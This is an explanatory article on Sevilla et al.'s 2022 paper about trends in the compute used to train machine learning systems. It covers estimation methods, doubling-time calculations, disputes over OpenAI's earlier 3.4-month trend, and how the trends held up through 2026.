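# Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning (Sevilla et al., 2022)

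## Measuring the computation behind AI, 2018 to 2021

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and four co-authors, collects estimates of the computation used to train 123 notable machine learning systems (programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules), the oldest dating from 1952. It finds that the computation per system doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards, and it proposes a separate trend for a group of very large models that began to appear in late 2015.

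Earlier work had also tracked the growth of the computation used to train AI models. In 2018, two researchers at OpenAI reported a doubling time of 3.4 months. By 2021, a critic was arguing that growth had nearly stopped. Much of the disagreement depends on how people define and estimate the amount of computation used.

### What the estimates count

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all recent AI, consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Almost all of this work is addition and multiplication. Each addition or multiplication of numbers in the computer's floating-point format is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the training run that produces the finished model.

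FLOP, a count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a machine performs per second. Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, compares an operation count to a distance, which takes more or less time to travel depending on the vehicle. Older sources often use the petaflop/s-day, the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Chips usually multiply and add in a single instruction, which by convention counts as two FLOP. Counting it as one makes the count too low by a factor of two.

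Developers usually train several versions of a model with different sizes and settings, then discard most of them. The training compute total excludes these trial runs. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, the research group that now maintains this kind of data, gives two reasons. Reproducing a model requires only the final version's training, and papers seldom report the trials. When a model is trained in a long general stage followed by a short specialised one, the guide recommends counting both.

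Training compute understates the compute needed to develop a model, and nobody outside the laboratory can say by how much. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, mention one automated model design project in which exploration used roughly as much compute as the final run. They also found that an earlier outside estimate of the energy Google used to search for a better network design was nearly 19 times too high, even before accounting for the efficiency of Google's data centres. The estimate assumed that the search trained full-size models, but Google had used smaller proxy models.

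*AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, gave the reason for counting operations. They wrote that progress in AI comes from better algorithms, more data and more compute. The first two are hard to measure, but compute is "unusually quantifiable". They chose compute per model, rather than chip speed or the size of the biggest data centre, because they thought it most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

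Two years later, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) provided firmer evidence for that link. The team trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The improvement is modest, but the trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten).

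Compute remains a partial measure of AI progress, since it leaves out gains from better algorithms. Heim cites another OpenAI result, which found that later methods could match AlexNet, a celebrated image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less compute. Systems that use more compute are also not always more important. In June 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, with a training run that Amodei and Hernandez put at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. A few months later DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that took about 20,000 times as much compute, but the transformer has surely mattered more.

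### Two ways to estimate training compute

Most developers do not publish the total compute used to train a model, so researchers estimate it from either the model's design or the hardware used for training.

Counting operations is simplest for a language model, which handles text as a string of tokens (words or fragments of words). The arithmetic, as Kaplan and colleagues set it out, goes like this:

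1. In the forward pass the model processes a token and makes its prediction. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so this costs 2 FLOP per parameter.
2. In the backward pass the computer works out how to change the parameters. For each layer of the network it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each calculation costs about as much as a forward pass, which adds 4 FLOP per parameter.
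3. Training therefore costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For N parameters and D tokens, training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, has about 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) calculate a total of 3.14 × 10²³ operations in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, using the unrounded parameter count. They leave out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, because it typically makes up less than 10% of the total in models like theirs.

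The rule needs adjusting for other designs. Some networks activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only the active ones count. Image networks often reuse the same parameters across a picture, so the estimate has to count connections instead. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still applies the rule to the main stage of training ordinary language models. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, the paper uses 8 FLOP per parameter for each token of those attempts, or 10 if a second, reference model also has to process the token.

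The hardware method needs no knowledge of the network:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Peak FLOP/s is the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run really achieves. It stays well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 chips for 30 days (2.592 million seconds), with a peak of 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip and a utilisation of 40%:

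1,000 × (2.592 × 10⁶) × (3.1 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

This imaginary run is about the size of GPT-3's. For the real one, Patterson and colleagues list 10,000 chips, 14.8 days and a measured speed of 24.6 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which again gives about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI supplied both the total and the speed, and the number of days may have been calculated from them. The measured speed was only 20% of the chip's peak, so an outsider who knew the number of chips and days but assumed 33% utilisation, the default OpenAI's researchers had used in 2018, would have overestimated the computation by about 70%.

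This is why Epoch AI, in its database guide *Estimation*, prefers to count operations when it can. The two methods tend to agree when both are possible. For AlexNet, Amodei and Hernandez got 0.0054 petaflop/s-days from the operations and 0.0058 from the hardware, and in Epoch AI's own comparison of several models the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. Estimates for poorly documented models are less certain. Epoch AI gives its best estimates an error of a factor of 3 either way, and its most speculative ones a factor of about 31. GPT-4 is in the speculative group because its estimate relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

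A twofold or threefold error has little effect on a curve that rises by a factor of hundreds of thousands, but it matters more when comparing two models. The dispute of 2021 depended largely on one such comparison.

### From slopes to doubling times

Researchers plot training compute on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and fit a line to the points. Its slope b is the number of OOMs gained per year. A doubling is 0.301 of an OOM (the base-10 logarithm of 2), so

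doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) / b ≈ 3.6 / b

For a doubling time of T months, compute grows each year by a factor of 2 to the power 12/T. Differences that look small in months become enormous within a few years:

| Doubling time | Slope (OOMs per year) | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 1.06 | 11.5× | about 200,000× |
| 6 months | 0.60 | 4× | about 1,000× |
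| 20 months | 0.18 | 1.5× | 8× |
| 24 months | 0.15 | 1.4× | 5.7× |

### "AI and compute" and the apparent stall

The 3.4-month doubling time comes from an analysis Amodei and Hernandez published in May 2018. Their chart shows 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero in late 2017. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, compute rose more than 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings in 61 months. At the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, it would have risen roughly sixfold. (AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* records that the post at first gave 3.5 months, and 18 months for Moore's law. OpenAI later changed both.) Better chips explained part of the rise, but Amodei and Hernandez attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to run more chips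 in parallel and were willing to pay for them. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop.

"AI and Compute" uses only fifteen data points, and some of them are odd. The selection criteria were that a result be well known, use a lot of compute for its time and come with enough information for an estimate. Yet the set includes DQN, a program for playing Atari games that used about 1/200 as much compute as AlexNet. Google's production translation system needed 10 to 100 times more training than its published description implied, so the analysis guessed a multiplier of about 32, the geometric mean. For a system that designs other networks, it counted all 12,800 networks trained along the way, despite its rule of counting only final training runs.

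In November 2019, Girish Sastry and three colleagues at OpenAI published an addendum that extended the series backwards with ten older papers. They found that compute doubled about every two years, close to Moore's law, from the perceptron, a simple neural network of the late 1950s, to 2012. They aimed only for the right order of magnitude with these older systems, whose papers often leave out the computer setup, and warned against strong conclusions. The booms and busts in AI funding hardly show up in their curve.

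Readers disagreed about what the 2018 post implied. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated how long the growth it reported could remain affordable. Compute for the largest runs was rising tenfold every year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, a technology company would reach $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government would reach 1% of GDP in five or six years. Much cheaper specialised chips might extend the trend by another three or four years, to a decade at most.

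Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that the trend, which many people took as a sign that very capable AI was closer than they had thought, could suggest the opposite. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would reach its financial limits sooner. Faster growth would still bring human-level AI closer if some fixed amount of compute were nearly sufficient for it, but Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make that case convincingly.

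In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and argued that growth had stalled just after OpenAI's post came out. The main comparison, as Sevilla and colleagues report it, is that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. The exact ratio is uncertain. Carey's estimate of 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI's total of 3,640 for GPT-3 put it at nearly 2. Either ratio supports the argument, because compute doubling every 3.4 months would have grown more than 500-fold in the 31 months between the two systems.

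Heim analysed a larger sample of 57 systems from 1957 to 2021, 28 of them newer than those in OpenAI's set. Over OpenAI's own period, AlexNet to AlphaZero, the doubling time was 3.6 months, which supported the original result. From 2012 to mid-2021 it was 6.2 months, slower but still rapid. But Heim found only three systems that had used more compute than AlphaGo Zero: GPT-3, the StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar and Google's chatbot Meena. Meena may not belong on that list, since Patterson and colleagues, using Google's own records, put it at 1.12 × 10²³ FLOP, about 30% below Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero. Heim declined to interpret the trends and pointed out that nobody had settled which models such a trend should include.

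The choice matters a lot when one project near the end of a short series used an unusually large amount of compute. AlphaGo Zero made compute appear to grow steeply before it and level off afterward. In 2021, the data were consistent with either the trend having ended or OpenAI having measured it on too few systems. Sevilla and colleagues later argued that OpenAI's trend line had combined two separate trends.

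## The 2022 paper: its data, its method and the three eras

Six researchers made the argument for two trends. Jaime Sevilla was at the University of Aberdeen, Lennart Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anson Ho at St Andrews, Tamay Besiroglu at MIT, Marius Hobbhahn at Tübingen and Pablo Villalobos at the Complutense University of Madrid. They posted the paper as a preprint in February 2022 and published it later that year at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks. By then they had founded Epoch AI, which began in April 2022, according to its *2022 impact report*. Epoch AI lists its founders as the six researchers and a software engineer, Edu Roldán.

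### The 123 systems

The new dataset had 123 systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's chart. The oldest was Theseus, a maze-solving robot that Claude Shannon built in 1952 (InfoQ, 2022).

To count as what Sevilla and colleagues call a "milestone model", a system had to learn and advance the state of the art, and its paper had to report experimental results. The system also had to be notable for at least one reason: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an especially important advance, or use in a prominent setting. Papers from 2020 onward had not had time to be cited much, so the six authors relied on their own judgement for those years, and the most recent part of the trend depends most on that judgement.

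Where a paper did not report its training compute, Sevilla and colleagues estimated it by counting operations or from the hardware and training time. Many papers omitted the hardware details too, so they often guessed the chip from the paper's year of publication and assumed a utilisation of 10%. That figure is low. GPT-3 achieved about 20%, so assuming 10% would have halved its compute estimate.

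Errors like this change the estimated doubling time only if they grow or shrink over the years. If every estimate is too low by the same factor, the whole trend line moves down and its slope stays the same. The slope would be wrong if, for example, later teams used their chips more efficiently but the assumed utilisation did not change.

### How the authors fitted the trends

For each period the authors fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute and took the doubling time from its slope. To see how much the result depended on the particular systems in the sample, they used a bootstrap, which works as follows:

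1. Draw a new sample of the same size at random from the original one, so that some systems appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Multiply each compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2, because the authors expected most estimates to be right within a factor of about two.
3. Fit the line again and record the slope.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

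The random factors are independent, so they largely cancel out across a big sample. The intervals account for independent errors in the estimates, but not for an error shared by all the estimates from one decade.

Sevilla et al. also identified unusual systems by giving each model a Z-score, the number of standard deviations its log compute lies above or below the average for models from around the same date. If a year's models average 10²¹ FLOP with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOMs, a model with 10¹⁸ FLOP has a Z-score of −2, and one with about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP has a Z-score of 0.76.

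The analysis excluded models with a compute Z-score below −2, many of which came from new areas of research, such as poker or hide-and-seek. Models from about 2016 on with a Z-score of 0.76 or above formed the large-scale group. Sevilla et al. first marked both kinds by eye on the chart, then chose thresholds that reproduced their selection.

The paper describes this procedure inconsistently. It compares each model with others published within 1.5 years in one passage and within 2 years in another. The number of excluded models is five in the text and seven in a figure caption. Five fits the total, since the main chart shows 118 of the 123 systems. These discrepancies are too small to undermine the contrast between the decades before and after 2010. Such discrepancies matter more for the large-scale group, which has 16, 19 or 20 models depending on the table.

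### Three doubling times

The main results are these:

| Period and models | Number of models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, without low outliers | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022, large-scale models | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The acceleration around 2010 is the most secure of these findings, because the intervals for the doubling times before and after it are far apart. The pre-2010 doubling time is less exact than it looks, because it comes from 19 systems spread over 58 years. The paper rounds it to 20 months in the abstract and 18 in the conclusion. These figures are all close to Moore's law, whose 24-month doubling time falls within the pre-2010 interval.

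The middle row contains a mistake from the original paper. Sevilla and colleagues print a fitted line that rises from 7 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP between 2010 and 2022, which would mean a doubling time of over 12 months. Elsewhere they give an end point of 2 × 10²² FLOP for regular-scale models, which agrees with the 5.7-month doubling time, and a much narrower interval of 5.1 to 6.2 months. The wrong end point and the wide interval both resemble the results of a separate fit for 2010 to 2016, so Sevilla and colleagues may have copied part of the row from that fit.

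Sevilla et al. preferred to date the start of the deep learning era (deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers) to 2010, though many accounts begin with AlexNet's victory in an image recognition contest in September 2012. Researchers had trained image networks on graphics processors, the chips that made AlexNet practical, as early as 2006. By 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues had built networks with up to nine hidden layers (Sevilla et al. count eight in AlexNet) and had greatly improved the record for reading handwritten digits. Speech recognition researchers were also turning to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012.

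Starting the deep learning era in 2010 or 2012 hardly changes the estimated doubling times. With all models included, compute doubled every 5.6 months from 2010 and every 5.7 months from 2012. If the earlier era runs to 2011 instead of 2009, its doubling time falls from 21.3 to 19.6 months. Sevilla et al. saw compute grow faster after the transition, but no sudden jump in its level.

No single field accounts for the fast growth either. Between 2009 and 2022, compute doubled every 4.8 months for language models and every 6.0 months for vision. For game-playing systems, the estimate is 4.5 months, with an interval from −4.1 to 35.5. A negative doubling time means that compute is shrinking, so the 13 game systems are too scattered to show even whether compute rose or fell. This complicates the history of the large-scale models, because several of the earliest and biggest played games.

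The line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to all models since 2010 shows compute rising from 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10²² FLOP, a factor of 60 million. In a 2023 summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Heim gave a factor of 55 million, which is what twelve years of doubling every 5.6 months produces. In their web summary, Sevilla and colleagues gave a factor of 10 billion, which their fit does not support. Growth that large would have required a doubling time of 4.3 months. The 10 billion figure may come from comparing a small model from 2010 with one of the largest from 2022.

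Even a 55-million-fold increase in training compute is far more than faster machines could provide. Heim noted that the top supercomputer became only about 245 times faster over the same period, and attributed most of the growth to higher spending.

### The difference from OpenAI's result

A doubling time of 5.7 months is much longer than OpenAI's 3.4 months. To find out why, Sevilla and colleagues split their data at AlphaZero, the last system in OpenAI's chart. The table gives doubling times in months, with 95% intervals in brackets. The large-scale column begins in September 2015, with the first version of AlphaGo.

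| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6) |
| Whole period | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) | 5.7 (5.0 to 6.8) | 10.7 (7.8 to 27.2) |

From 2012 to 2017, the period OpenAI studied, the new dataset shows a doubling time of 3.7 months, based on 31 systems. This is close to OpenAI's figure of 3.4 months, so OpenAI measured those years about right despite its small sample. Sevilla and colleagues conclude in their web summary that many analyses based on OpenAI's figure overstated the speed of growth by about a factor of two. That criticism applies to people who projected the 2012 to 2017 pace into later years.

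In the first column, compute doubled every 3.7 months in the first part and every 4.5 months in the second, but every 5.7 months overall. The overall rate is slower because the second line starts below the end of the first. The first rises from 10¹⁶ to 10²¹ FLOP, while the second starts about 20 times lower, at 5 × 10¹⁹, and rises to 10²³. A single line fitted across this drop is flatter than either part.

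Sevilla and colleagues offer two readings. The first is that there is a single trend, which slowed slightly after 2017. The second is that a group of very large models split off from the rest in late 2015, and that OpenAI's line was so steep because it started with regular-scale models and ended with models from the new group. Under the second reading, the training compute of regular-scale models grew at about the same pace throughout, doubling every 4.5 months before 2017 and every 4.2 months after.

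Sevilla et al. preferred two trends partly because they thought these better predicted what happened after 2017, when, as Lyzhov had argued, OpenAI's single trend failed. Another reason was their belief that companies had begun to spend on a different scale. They cited outside cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. They warned that these estimates were rough, and Carey had earlier used a figure of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero.

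Their table only partly supports the first reason. The large-scale models explain some of the drop at the end of 2017, since excluding them shrinks it from a factor of 20 to a factor of 5. But the regular-scale trend still looks slower over the whole period than in either part of it. The large-scale trend also changes abruptly, with its doubling time going from 3.0 to 8.7 months, and the intervals do not overlap. Using two trends therefore moves most of the 2017 break into the large-scale group rather than removing it.

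The AlphaGo programs are a likely cause. AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system in the team's dataset, and AlphaGo Zero doubled that within the year.

### Are the largest models a separate group?

Sevilla and colleagues describe the three eras as one of the paper's "more speculative contributions". StellaAthena, a user of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI, was more critical. In a comment listed in *All of StellaAthena's Comments + Replies*, the user wrote that they seemed to have taken "a handful of the most expensive models each year" and given them a new label. StellaAthena asked why the large language models Turing-NLG, GPT-J, GShard and Switch Transformer were excluded from the large-scale era, and suggested that a slightly different sample of papers might lead to very different conclusions. The critic was almost certainly Stella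 Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that trains open language models. The username stellaathena appears under her name on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the LessWrong user writes about EleutherAI's projects as a participant.

Sevilla replied that suspicion was reasonable and described the selection as "half intuition and half convenience". Sevilla added that 13 systems could fairly be placed on either side of the line, including three of Biderman's four examples. That is a large number for a group of about 20. Sevilla still defended the distinction, because companies had suddenly raised their budgets for some flagship projects around 2016 and a single trend explained that jump less well.

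The authors then added a test to the paper. They lowered the threshold and fitted the trends for 2016 to 2022 again:

| Threshold | Large-scale models | Their doubling time | Doubling time of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months | 6.0 months |
| Z = 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months | 6.0 months |
| Z = 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months | 6.7 months |

The test addresses the concern that the slower growth of large models depends on the exact threshold. It cannot address Biderman's main objection, because a threshold picks out the models that used the most compute in each period whether or not they form a distinct group. If the log compute of all models followed a single bell curve, about 22% of them would have a Z-score above 0.76, and the paper's large-scale group makes up 24% of the sample. At the lowest threshold, the share is 39%, against 29% for a bell curve. The excess might come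 from a second cluster, or from a few models that used very little compute and pull the average down. Telling these apart would have required looking for a gap or a second peak in the compute of models from the same date, or checking whether two groups fit better than one by more than the extra flexibility alone would explain.

Record-setting models, which used more compute than any system before them, provide stronger evidence for a break because choosing them requires no threshold. The fitted line for 2009 to 2016 ends at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The line for 2016 to 2022 begins at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or at 10²¹ without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The record jumped by a factor of at least several hundred. Each line rests on fewer than ten models, and Sevilla et al. caution that a few extravagant projects can dominate such a series.

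However, the records do not show slower growth after the jump. They doubled every 7.2 months before it and, without the two AlphaGo systems, every 7.5 months after it. With those systems, the later doubling time is 8.5 months in the paper's table but a year in its text. A single large rise in what companies would pay, followed by growth at nearly the old rate, fits these numbers at least as well as a new, slower trend.

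The paper also gives two different figures for the gap in training compute between the large models and the others. The gap is 10 to 100-fold in the abstract, but 100 to 1,000-fold in the conclusion, which describes the start of the trend. The fitted lines explain the difference. The large-scale line is about 1,300 times higher than the regular-scale line in 2016, but only about 30 times higher by 2022, because the lower line was rising faster. At those rates, the lines would have met around 2027, and ordinary models would then have overtaken the largest ones. That is impossible by definition, so at least one of the slopes had to change within a few years.

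*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* gives several possible explanations for the slower growth of large models, besides noise in a small sample. The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 had made processors scarce and expensive. Very large training runs require engineers to divide a model among many machines, and few teams had the skills. Budgets may also have reached a limit. Microsoft had reportedly given OpenAI $500 million in computing credits, which would have capped the cost of any training run if they were OpenAI's entire computing budget. Companies may also have trained larger models without announcing them.

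### Selection bias

Secrecy affects the whole dataset, because nearly all of it comes from academic publications in English. The dataset leaves out systems that companies never described and systems whose papers gave too little detail to estimate the compute. Secrecy also kept the authors from studying the compute needed to run models after training. Heim told a reader, in an exchange that InfoQ reported, that developers share those figures even less often.

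Sevilla and colleagues also acknowledge that their idea of a notable system favours large and recent models. They expected this bias to make their doubling times too long, since the largest models seemed to be growing more slowly than the rest. But it could as easily make them too short. If people remember the systems of the 1990s for their ideas and those of 2020 for their size, the sample will contain small models from the 1990s and very large ones from 2020, and the fitted trend will be too steep.

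A larger sample would include more obscure papers with smaller budgets. If these were spread evenly over the years, they would lower the trend line without changing the doubling time. But minor papers from recent years are easier to find than those from the 1970s. Sevilla et al. expected that collecting more minor papers would slightly lengthen the doubling time before 2010. For the recent eras, they expected it to shorten, because the smaller models would outweigh the large ones, whose compute grows more slowly.

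## How the trends held up, 2022 to 2026

At the end of 2023, the slower growth in compute for the largest models still looked real. In *Scaling AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2023) selected the models in Epoch AI's database that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. Lohn fitted a straight line and a line whose slope could change once, then compared them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra adjustable number. A difference of 5 to 10 counts as strong evidence for the line with the lower score. The line with a change in slope scored 32 lower, and it showed growth slowing after about 2017.

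Lohn thought diminishing returns were the likely cause. From OpenAI's published results for GPT-4, Lohn calculated that a $10 million model would solve a set of programming problems 64% of the time, a $100 million model 74% and a trillion-dollar model just over 91%. The gaps between OpenAI's GPT models had also lengthened, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. Companies seemed to be growing reluctant to pay for more. This explanation has not held up well, because within two years Elon Musk's company xAI trained a model with over 20 times GPT-4's compute. Lohn was right, though, that nobody would be able to resume the pace of the 2010s, when compute doubled every 3.4 months by OpenAI's measurement.

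### The 2024 update

In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated its own analysis with 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010. The 2022 paper had 98 for those years. The doubling times here follow from the growth rates:

| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | from 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7 to 4.6 | 5.9 months |
| Frontier models | from 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9 to 5.7 | 5.0 months |
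| Frontier models, recent | from about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6 to 4.9 | 5.8 months |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4 to 12.2 | 3.7 months |
| Top ten language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1 to 7.3 | 5.2 months |

The first row is close to the 2022 paper's 4.4× a year, but the two samples share most of their years. Models released after February 2022 also give 4.4× a year, with an interval from 1.5× to 11.8×. That range includes growth as fast as OpenAI's old doubling time of 3.4 months and as slow as the 20-month doubling time of the era before 2010, so the two years of new data are weak evidence on their own.

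Training compute grew fastest for language models because they started far behind the largest systems in other fields. GPT-3 caught up in about 2020, and after that the training compute of the largest language models grew at about the same rate as that of other frontier models.

The update also dropped the Z-score rule that had defined large-scale models in 2022. Under that rule, adding small models to the database could change which of the others counted as large. Epoch AI now calls a model a frontier model if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. Any cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20 gives similar growth, between 5.15× and 5.44× a year.

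Replacing the old definition matters much more. On the same data from 2010 to 2024, the old definition would have given growth of 3.7× a year instead of the new one's 5.3×, a difference that compounds to a factor of 36 in ten years. The paper's 2.3× for large-scale models covered only the years since late 2015, so the 3.7× does not correct it. The new definition has its own weakness, because the compute needed to enter the top ten can only rise. If developers turned to smaller models, those models would drop out of the sample and the trend would hardly reflect the change.

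### Did the frontier slow down?

Epoch AI tested for a slowdown by fitting several curves to the frontier models. One was a straight line on the logarithmic scale, one had a kink, and one could both jump and change slope at the break. A fourth, in which growth keeps accelerating, fitted much worse. Epoch AI ran each comparison twice, with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero:

| Fit | BIC, all frontier models | Recent growth per year | BIC, without the two AlphaGo systems | Recent growth per year |
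|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 239.3 | 5.3× | 222.4 | 5.3× |
| Kink | 201.4 | 3.3× | 201.5 | 4.2× |
| Jump and new slope | 195.1 | 4.4× | 203.2 | 4.8× |

A line with a kink or a jump fits clearly better than a straight one, and does so in all 1,000 resampled datasets. The size of the slowdown is much less certain. The kinked line puts recent growth at 3.3× or 4.2× a year, depending on whether two frontier systems are included. With them included, Epoch AI calls the kinked fit the best, although its own BIC scores favour the jump, which gives 4.4×. For the wider set of notable models, neither a kink nor a jump improves on a straight line.

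All the recent rates in the table are well above the 2.3× a year that the 2022 paper found for large-scale models. The slowdown that Lohn saw appears in the new data in a milder form. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers could grow their experiments quickly before 2018 because they were using only a small part of the available chips, but that beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

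Epoch AI preferred to leave out the two AlphaGo systems because, unusually, they learned by reinforcement learning and used most of their compute to simulate games for training data. That distinction was reasonable in early 2024 but is harder to defend now, because language models also spend a growing part of their training generating attempts at problems and learning from the results.

### Testing the 2022 lines

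The largest known training run of 2025 was for Grok 4, which xAI released that July. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,700 times the approximately 3 × 10²³ FLOP used for GPT-3 in May 2020.

5 × 10²⁶ / 3 × 10²³ ≈ 1,670, or 10.7 doublings

61 months / 10.7 ≈ 5.7 months per doubling

The paper's large-scale trend held up much worse than its main trend for the deep learning era. The large-scale line was at about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2022. At one doubling every 9.9 months, it would have reached only 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by July 2025, about 1/35 of Grok 4's training compute. GPT-4 was already about ten times above the line in March 2023.

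The comparison is a little unfair to the large-scale line, because the line runs through the middle of its group and Grok 4 set a record. But starting the slow rate from GPT-3 still gives only 2.2 × 10²⁵, about 1/23 of Grok 4's compute. The paper's line for all models is also far below the record, since it stood at 6 × 10²² in 2022 and would have been near 10²⁵ by July 2025. So the faster rate predicted the records well only when it was applied to an earlier record, which was not quite what the paper had measured.

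The result also depends on which two systems one compares:

| From | To | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.5 months |
| GPT-3 | Grok-3 (February 2025) | 5.4 months |
| GPT-3 | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.7 months |
| GPT-3 | September 2026, with Grok 4 still the largest known run | 7.1 months |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | Grok 4 | 8.0 months |

Measuring growth from AlphaGo Zero, an extreme system for its time, gives a rate about midway between the paper's two. The slower trend's projection was still too far off for a different starting point to correct. Sevilla and colleagues had listed noise in a small sample as one possible reason for the slower trend, and noise now seems to be a good part of the explanation.

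Epoch AI did a similar exercise in its 2024 update. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at 4× a year gives 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra at their release dates, compared with estimates of 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. This match is less impressive than it seems because the growth rate was partly based on those same models. Using only data up to June 2020, Epoch AI would have had to choose between 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models, which give 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.

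### The largest models and the best ones

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of headline figures, put the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. It put total growth among the five largest models at about 10,000-fold. Growth of that size takes 5.7 years at 5× a year, so a trend starting in 2020 would extend only to late 2025. The rate may therefore be weak evidence about growth in 2026. According to a footnote in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025.

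In September 2026, 14 months after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed it as the largest known training run. Had growth continued at 5× a year, the record would have been above 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Either somebody has trained a model that large without publishing enough to estimate its compute, or growth has slowed.

There is good evidence that some leading developers held back on training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less of it than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before.

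The change came from post-training, the second stage of training. A language model first learns to predict text in pretraining, and post-training then shapes how it answers. Most developers used to use about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. In late 2024 they began to use reinforcement learning in post-training to produce "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, the pretraining budget could fall from $200 million to $20 million while the post-training budget stayed at $2 million.

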